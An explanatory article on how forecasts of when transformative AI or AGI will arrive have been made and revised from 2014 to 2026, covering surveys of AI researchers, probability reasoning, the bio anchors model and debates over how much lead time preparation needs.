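# When will transformative AI arrive, and is a decade enough time to prepare? How forecasts and public positions have shifted

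## What a forecast of arrival does and does not say

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, company executives and forecasting groups publish them, and over the past decade most of these forecasts have moved closer to the present. Opinion about what counts as early or late has also changed, so a forecast of "about ten years" that sounded alarmist in 2015 sounded reassuring in 2025.

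In 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, commented on the website Edge that AI put the world at risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that the comment soon disappeared from the site. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual Luddite Award to supposed enemies of progress. ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and they won the public vote. The foundation's president complained in ITIF (2016) that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had contributed to "feverish hand-wringing".

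The award went to warnings of danger regardless of their date, but few senior scientists would have defended a date that early. In March 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had the main American AI association ask its elected fellows when "superintelligence" would arrive, defined as an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that none of the 80 who replied chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

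In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on a podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about a decade away. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, called this a "sobering assessment". At the time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was predicting AI beyond any human specialist by 2030, and Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026. Karpathy described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but he objected to the gloomy reading, saying that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

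The same number fell on the other side of the average because expectations had shifted. It also referred to different events, since Musk was talking about danger, the fellows about superintelligence and Karpathy about AGI.

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, but definitions vary a good deal. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. It requires a system on commercial sale to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful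 non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasting website Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls that definition too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, and also too loose, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defends the vague term "transformative AI" by comparing it to a cloud that hikers climb into. It makes sense for the hikers to plan for the cloud from the valley floor, even though they can't name the step at which they enter it. The term stops being useful up close, and Ord thought it was already debatable in 2026 whether AI had entered the cloud.

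Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often use a measurable threshold instead, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and respondents were told to consider feasibility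 and ignore adoption.

Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. The researchers' combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant, AI researcher) and were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. They may also have pictured firms actually replacing their staff, despite being instructed not to. Anyone quoting "what AI researchers expect" can therefore cite either of two dates, 69 years apart, from the same survey.

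Two people can also agree completely about the technology and still give different dates. Suppose an AI researcher and an economist both believe that some company will have a system capable of most office work in 2030, and that employers will then need fifteen years to reorganise around it. If asked when AI will arrive, the researcher answers 2030 and the economist answers 2045. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar pair to separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people put it to work, and its effects show up in productivity, employment or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when its effects will show up.

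Better definitions would not settle every disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median forecast was around 2031, while Erdil argued for several decades. They disagree less about how fast AI will improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of its ability, than about how much a benchmark score reveals about how far AI still has to go.

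### The distribution behind the date

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to transformative AI arriving in each future year, and some probability to its never arriving. The single year reported in headlines is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The median doesn't show how much of the probability falls in the early years or how far into the future the rest extends.

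The simplest case shows how much that can matter. Assume the chance of arrival is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of still waiting after T years is (1 − p)^T. If the median is m years, then (1 − p)^m = 1/2, so 1 − p = 2^(−1/m), and the chance of arrival within T years is

1 − 2^(−T/m)

With a median forecast of 20 years, the yearly chance of arrival is about 3.4%, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 2^(−1/2), or about 29%.

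| Median | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 10 years | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 years | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 30 years | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 50 years | 7% | 13% | 24% |

In Etzioni's poll, a fellow with a median of 30 years would have ticked "more than 25 years". On the constant-chance assumption, the same fellow would also have given superintelligence a 21% chance within ten years and a 44% chance within 25, but the poll had no way to record this. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell in MIT Technology Review, made a related objection. In an earlier survey of much-cited AI researchers, more than half had put the date for even a 50% chance more than 25 years away, so Etzioni's result was predictable, and it had no bearing on whether the respondents were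 worried.

A constant yearly chance also means that the expected wait stays the same however many years pass without the event. Someone who said "20 years" in 2005 and again in 2025 could have been consistent. In one limited set of past predictions, forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whatever the year. Sarma and colleagues count this as a bias, and it may well be one, but the pattern alone does not prove it.

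Real forecasts do not assume a constant yearly chance of arrival. That assumption makes the coming year the most likely single year for arrival, which few forecasters believe, and it puts too little probability on late dates. Ord reproduces a 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. He put the 10% point at 2027 and the 90% point some time after 2050, whereas a constant chance with the same median would have reached 90% by about 2039.

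Much recent progress has come from spending more each year on computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that this cannot go on indefinitely, because a trillion-dollar computing cluster is probably near the limit of what the American economy could sustain. If the spending surge ends around 2030 without AGI, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year should fall afterwards, which explains the long tail.

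Ord also divides Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential terms, giving 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the pace of science. The median is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. In Ord's view, "we don't know" summarises such a curve better than any single year, partly because most listeners hear a named year as a deadline and complain once it has passed.

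Group medians need even more careful reading. Grace and colleagues got 2047 by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves, so the date summarizes widely scattered opinions, not a consensus. Some medians are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as the median year for its strict form of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Taken at face value, the two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

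### Arrival, spread and response

Public argument about timelines tends to merge three questions: when a milestone will arrive, how fast its effects will spread, and what anyone should do now. Roytburg reports that after Karpathy gave a date for AGI in an interview, the chief executive of a prediction-market company said that if the interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. This response treated a forecast of arrival as a judgement on share prices. Ten years earlier, ITIF had answered warnings about AI partly by objecting that panic would discourage investment, which is irrelevant to whether the warnings were right.

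Past technologies have spread at very different speeds. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. They also point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that capable AI might help deploy itself. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not a suitable choice to run Apple. Learning a firm's culture and living through its crises could add between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

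Forecasters seem to find this second question harder. Epoch AI looked at 421 people's predictions for 2025 and found that the median was close on most of the benchmarks. But the combined revenue of three leading AI companies was nearly double the forecast, and public concern about technology was about a third of what was forecast. One forecast was too low and the other too high, so they do not support a general rule that effects arrive late.

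What to do now depends not only on the forecast arrival date but also on factors such as how many years a precaution takes to work once started and how much harm would come from acting too soon or too late. Sarma and colleagues remark that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and reasonably make different choices.

Critics accuse someone of "hype" when they think that person describes AI as advancing faster than the evidence shows, often to raise money, and of "anti-hype" when they think the person describes it as advancing more slowly. In 2015 the usual label was "alarmist", which added an accusation of fearmongering. These labels fit people badly, because both AI's promoters and those who fear catastrophe talk about early dates. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution.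 Someone who stresses that AI could transform the world in a few years may have the same forecast as someone who stresses that it will more likely take 10 to 20.

### Who makes the forecasts

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. When asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of arriving, they gave a date 17 years away, but the probabilities they gave for certain fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

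Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and they benefit from excitement about it. Because of that incentive, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, discounts the arrival dates they forecast. It still gives those dates some weight because the leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though they have erred on the optimistic side.

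Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but mostly on political events a year or so away, and that skill may not carry over to something with no precedent. Most of them also don't know AI well. They gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened in July of that year. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the campaigning website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites this miss. Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, reacts faster to news but appears to attract people who already think AI is important.

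Modellers project when measurable quantities, such as computing power and its price, will reach a level thought sufficient for human-like ability. Readers can inspect the assumptions, which is an advantage, but the projected date depends heavily on them. According to Sarma and colleagues, putting newer trend data into one influential family of models moves the central estimate from about 2040 to about 2030.

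The general public mostly lacks close knowledge of AI systems and tends to expect slower progress than specialists do. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Comparisons between the public and specialists can mislead if the questions differ. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey that asked Americans about machines better than the median human at "almost all" economically relevant tasks, a less demanding definition than AI researchers had been given for the same term.

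## 2014 to 2021: an event expected in decades

In 2016, having "short timelines" meant thinking very advanced AI might arrive in ten or twenty years. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the usual argument of that period in a 2025 essay. People with short timelines said that safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies could take years or decades, so work should start at once. People with long timelines answered that they saw no evidence of such systems arriving within, say, thirty years, and that bias, surveillance and poor working conditions deserved attention instead.

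In the published exchange, differences over when AI would arrive only partly explained the disagreement between the two sides. Some of the people who argued hardest for preparing early expected AI later than most AI researchers did, and at least one prominent opponent doubted that early work could achieve anything.

### Whether to start early

In May 2014, after the release of a Hollywood film about AI, three physicists and a computer scientist complained in The Independent that almost nobody was taking the subject seriously. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014) compared the situation to receiving a message from a superior alien civilisation that said "We'll arrive in a few decades." Humanity would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here", they wrote, but this was more or less its response to AI. They said that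 little serious research on the risks was being done outside a handful of non-profit institutes.

The comparison depends on an assumption about lead time, the years between starting to prepare and being ready. If humanity could get ready for the aliens in a month, it could safely do nothing for the first few decades. In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the assumption explicit in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin anyway, because a good outcome would probably need "several decades of research and coordination effort", much as climate change does. Muehlhauser did not explain where "several decades" came from. He also allowed that the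 technical problems might seem easier after more research, or that countries might simply cooperate, as they had over ozone-damaging chemicals.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively yet. He also thought human-level AI was far away for a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that human learning must work very differently, and that AI would need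 significantly new ideas to match it. In a Quora answer given in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to misallocate resources, when job losses were the more likely problem.

Ng made one claim about timing and another about whether early work would be useful, and the second matters more. If nobody can do productive safety work until the dangerous kind of system is in view, a forecast of 2040 gives no more reason to start in 2015 than a forecast of 2400. Comparisons with aliens or climate change were therefore unlikely to persuade Ng, since they only work if there is something useful to do. A more direct answer came in 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published a list of safety problems that could be studied with the machine-learning methods of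 the day.

Oren Etzioni polled 193 AI fellows that year, and 41% of them answered, according to AI Impacts. Most respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Russell, a co-author of the alien comparison, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They argued that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

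Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, called extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did little to resolve the disagreement about evidence.

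Etzioni argued most clearly in 2020 that there would be time to prepare after a warning. He expected certain developments to serve as canaries in the coal mine, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. After any one of these appeared, he argued, there would still be ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must not do. On this view, society can wait for a signal because preparation takes less time than the last stretch of AI development.

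Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued in a 2017 essay that no such signal would come. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. A student alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argues that people look around to see whether anyone else is alarmed, while everyone is trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without feeling foolish.

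Yudkowsky expected only ambiguous signs that advanced AI was near, because people can respond to any impressive result by saying the task was easier than it looked. He didn't expect experts to be much help either. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was running one. Yudkowsky argued that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows, and most experts don't work on that project.

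Yudkowsky had also questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed at a conference that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He thought that if they could barely say what was impossible in two years, they could not know what was impossible in ten.

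His position on lead time is therefore close to the opposite of Etzioni's. There would be almost no time between an agreed warning and the arrival of AGI, so any preparation that takes longer has to begin under uncertainty. His choice of examples is the weak point, because Wright and Fermi are famous for having been wrong, and Yudkowsky did not count the experts who said "fifty years" and were right. He granted that such people existed, and argued that a breakthrough feels just as distant from the inside whether it is two years away or fifty. That is a good reason to distrust confident long forecasts, but it is not evidence that AGI will arrive soon.

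### A 10% chance by 2036

Holden Karnofsky needed a probability to decide how much of a funder's money should go to AI risk. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 1%. Karnofsky's justification was 8,500 words long, according to Toner.

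This is a modest claim. If the yearly chance of arrival never changed, a 10% chance in 20 years would mean a yearly chance of about half a percent and a median arrival date in the 2140s, some 130 years away. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI was also fairly generous, since it did not require AI to match humans at everything. AI could qualify by doing scientists' work well enough to drive a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, or by doing the jobs that most of the world's full-time workers held in 2016, at similar cost.

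The argument was long partly because Karnofsky had so little evidence to cite. He thought the most useful survey was Bostrom and Vincent Müller's 2014 poll of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Asked when there would be a 10% chance of AI able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, the researchers gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Both dates fell inside his window, but he suspected the respondents had answered without much thought. Comparisons between computers and the processing power of the brain helped even less, because they showed when the hardware might be ready but very little about the software.

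He relied mainly on conversations with three technical advisers, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They pointed out that one broad method, deep learning, had contributed to recent progress in several areas. On a standard image-recognition test, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Speech recognition had improved about as sharply, and in March 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. On this view, perhaps one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

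The advisers and three other researchers then tried to list the core problems AI had not yet solved. The list did not look especially long, several problems seemed likely to share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Their own estimates suggested a chance of at least 10%. Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list could have lowered his figure a good deal.

Readers could not check most of this because the conversations were undocumented and the list was unpublished. The advisers were friends of Karnofsky's who were early in their careers, and researchers willing to spend months mapping a route to human-level AI probably think it is nearer than their colleagues do. Karnofsky admitted all of this and did not expect to convince outsiders.

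He also addressed readers who remembered earlier promises about AI, replying that researchers had been overoptimistic in at least one period before the mid-1970s but fairly circumspect since then. He had himself raised concerns in the past about appeals for money based on a made-up small probability of an enormous outcome. To show that 10% was not just a number he was unable to rule out, he listed things he thought less likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, which he gave a chance of 5% or less.

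### Hinton and the radiologists

Later in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made a much more confident forecast. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a machine-learning conference in Toronto. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the other two prominent researchers on stage objected. The forecast seemed convincing at the time because image recognition was deep learning's greatest strength.

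The forecast's five-year mark passed in 2021, and by the middle of 2026 its ten-year mark was close. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average American radiologist's 2025 salary at $571,000. Eight years after the forecast, a young doctor writing in The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with scans at some centres backlogged for months. The doctor also knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

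Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly. According to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, he says he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and an AI to interpret most images together.

The explanation shows that the main mistake was treating a task as an occupation. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Even when software makes each radiologist faster at image analysis, hospitals may need just as many radiologists if they order more scans. This is another example of the gap between what AI can do and its effect on jobs, and in radiology there was a shortage instead of the forecast decline.

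Gans separates the prediction from the advice, which was riskier. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025 and might work until the 2050s. A long training period is usually a reason to plan early, but here planning early around a confident forecast would have made the shortage worse. One occupation is weak evidence about whether AGI forecasts tend to be too early, but it shows that preparing too early can do harm.

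### From computing power to a date

In a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors", or "bio anchors", Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, tried to make the reasoning behind a forecast explicit enough for others to inspect. The blogger Scott Alexander calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten.

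The method assumes that AI becomes more capable as developers use more computation to train it. A forecaster can then estimate when transformative AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would need and when somebody will be able to afford that much. The calculation has four parts, and a simplified version of one path through it follows.

1. **Computation needed.** Suppose the system must do about as much computation as a human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier explainer, follows Cotra's reasoning from there. Such a system would have about 10^15 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Patterns from past projects suggest that training it would take H × 10^30 operations. H is the "horizon", the time in seconds before the system can learn how well it has done. For a slot machine that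 is one second, and for founding a company it might be ten years. With a horizon of one hour, H is 3,600 and training takes 3.6 × 10^33 operations, tens of billions of times as many as GPT-3 needed.

2. **Price of computation.** Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020. The training run would therefore have cost $36 quadrillion, or roughly 400 times the world's annual output. Cotra expected the price to halve about every two and a half years.

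3. **Algorithmic progress.** Researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Cotra's forecast amounted to a gain in efficiency of about 30% a year.

4. **Spending.** Somebody has to be willing to pay. Cotra projected that budgets would grow over time, but for simplicity, take $50 billion as the most that anyone would spend on one training run.

If t is the number of years after 2020, the system becomes affordable when

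50 billion × 10^17 × 2^(t/2.5) × 1.3^t = 3.6 × 10^33

The solution is t = 25 years, which gives a date of 2045. By then the price of computation has halved ten times, making the run about 1,000 times cheaper, and better algorithms have made it about 700 times cheaper again. Together, these reduce the cost of the run from $36 quadrillion to $50 billion.

Other anchors used different horizons or biological quantities, including all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra averaged all the anchors, weighting each by how plausible it seemed, and left a 20% chance that no affordable amount of computation would be enough with the techniques of 2020. The resulting median was a little after 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036, a year that Cotra reported to check Karnofsky's earlier claim.

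Even supporters did not treat the median as precise. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on reasonable forecasts.

### An estimate from past failures

In 2021, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe if they knew almost nothing about AI except that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. This person doesn't know the yearly chance of success, so they can't use the constant chance described earlier. Each year of failure should also make them think the problem is somewhat harder.

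Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, handles this kind of ignorance by starting with a 1/2 chance of success on the first try and lowering it after each failure. A 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year is absurd, so Davidson replaced it with a smaller starting value based on how often other ambitious research efforts succeed. If the chance in the first year is 1/n, then after F years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(n + F), and the chance of success within the next k years is

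k / (n + F + k − 1)

Davidson's central starting value was 1/300. Given 64 years of failure by 2020, the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%. Starting values of 1/1,000 and 1/100 give 1.5% and 9%.

Counting calendar years probably understates the effort, though, because the number of researchers and their computing power had both grown quickly. If each "try" is a fixed amount of research or a fixed increase in computation, the years after 2020 contain many more tries than the years before. After allowing for this, Davidson raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI to about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and to about 20% by 2100.

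These numbers still depend on judgement, especially about which research efforts AI resembles. But they made it harder to argue that someone who doesn't know the details should assume a negligible chance. A forecast of 0.1% by 2036 now needed a specific reason. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" looked only slightly higher than what someone might estimate without knowing the details, though the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because Karnofsky, Cotra and Davidson were colleagues.

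### The revision and the retrospectives

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra brought the median forward to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. The main reason was that Cotra had lowered the threshold for what an AI system would need to do. Cotra had previously pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, particularly scientific research. Now automating most of AI research seemed sufficient, because the resulting systems would speed up everything else. A smaller model with a shorter training horizon might be enough for this narrower job. Cotra also found that computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than the report assumed. In the example above, that correction alone moves the date about four years earlier.

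The revised median now looks late to many forecasters as well. In his retrospective, Alexander asks how the model could be right about so much, including the enormous growth of data centres, and still be about twenty years out. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the model's inputs with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and price were fairly close, but she expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient. That underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, which is the right scale because the growth rates multiply.

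Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the one of the report's four main components that "I have spent the least time thinking about". The estimate came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs. The study found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra then reduced that rate, reasoning that progress would be slower on a broad task that nobody could optimise for directly. Later research suggested that progress would instead be faster, because efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple gains, and much faster on hard ones, and matching AlexNet was easy by then.

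The simplified path shows how much this matters by changing only the horizon and the yearly gain from better algorithms. Everything else in the table stays the same, including the $50 billion limit.

| Training horizon | Gain of 1.3 times a year | 1.7 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 2030 | 2027 | 2024 |
| One hour | 2045 | 2037 | 2030 |
| One year | 2062 | 2048 | 2036 |

Changing one rate moves the one-hour path from 2045 to 2030. Crox got a similar result with Davidson's more elaborate 2023 model, which also includes the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Using Epoch's figures moves that model's median from 2043 to 2030.

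The horizon matters about as much as the algorithms in this simple version. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that it mattered less in the full model, because the very short and very long horizons cancelled out and left an average near the most plausible value, somewhere between hours and days. He concedes that this may have been luck.

Some critics had identified the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and mentioned the thin evidence for the algorithmic forecast almost as an aside. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would find better ones first. He was right that 2050 was too late, but Alexander attributes this to existing methods improving faster than expected. Other readers disagree, because they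 count the "reasoning" models of 2024, which improve their answers by doing more computation when used, as the sort of new method Yudkowsky had in mind.

One reader suggested in the Astral Codex Ten comments that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other input would have shifted to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice because there was hardly any other research to use, and that even rounding the rate up would have given a date that was too late. The reader answered that Cotra did have a choice, since the 2022 revision shortened the forecast in several other ways, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Nobody accused Cotra of dishonesty, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

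Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had made a more practical criticism after about two years. He said Cotra had entered important quantities, including the rate of algorithmic progress, as single numbers when they should have been ranges, so the model's range of likely dates was too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the date Alexander considered the current median in 2026, so it had not worked very well as a bound either.

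## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT and the shift in expert forecasts

Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 in the summer of 2022, when few people outside the field had used a language model. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. By the end of 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved up by 13 years, and two founders of deep learning had publicly abandoned their old estimates.

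### The AI Impacts surveys

The best record of the change is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, her team asked almost the same questions of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 survey, which ran from June to August, and the 2023 survey, which ran in October.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by |
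|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 was released in that period. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself was only about two years earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. Grace and colleagues found that this drop was very unlikely to be due to chance. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

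The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals, up from two in the earlier surveys. The wider coverage doesn't explain the change, since researchers from the four new venues answered similarly to those from the original two.

The 15% response rate could bias the results, because people who find the subject exciting or alarming may be more willing to answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tried to limit this by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitations and paying respondents about $50. Of those who answered one question, 95% reached the last page. The team also compared respondents with people who had ignored the invitation. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, but those who did expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.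 Grace still asks readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

AI Impacts did not publish its fourth survey until September 2026, under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, followed by "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were nearly two years old by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates them to December 2024 and notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. The delay mattered because people kept quoting the previous survey as current. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 as the latest large-scale expert forecast, although its respondents had answered in October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4.

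### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts built the whole probability curve from those.

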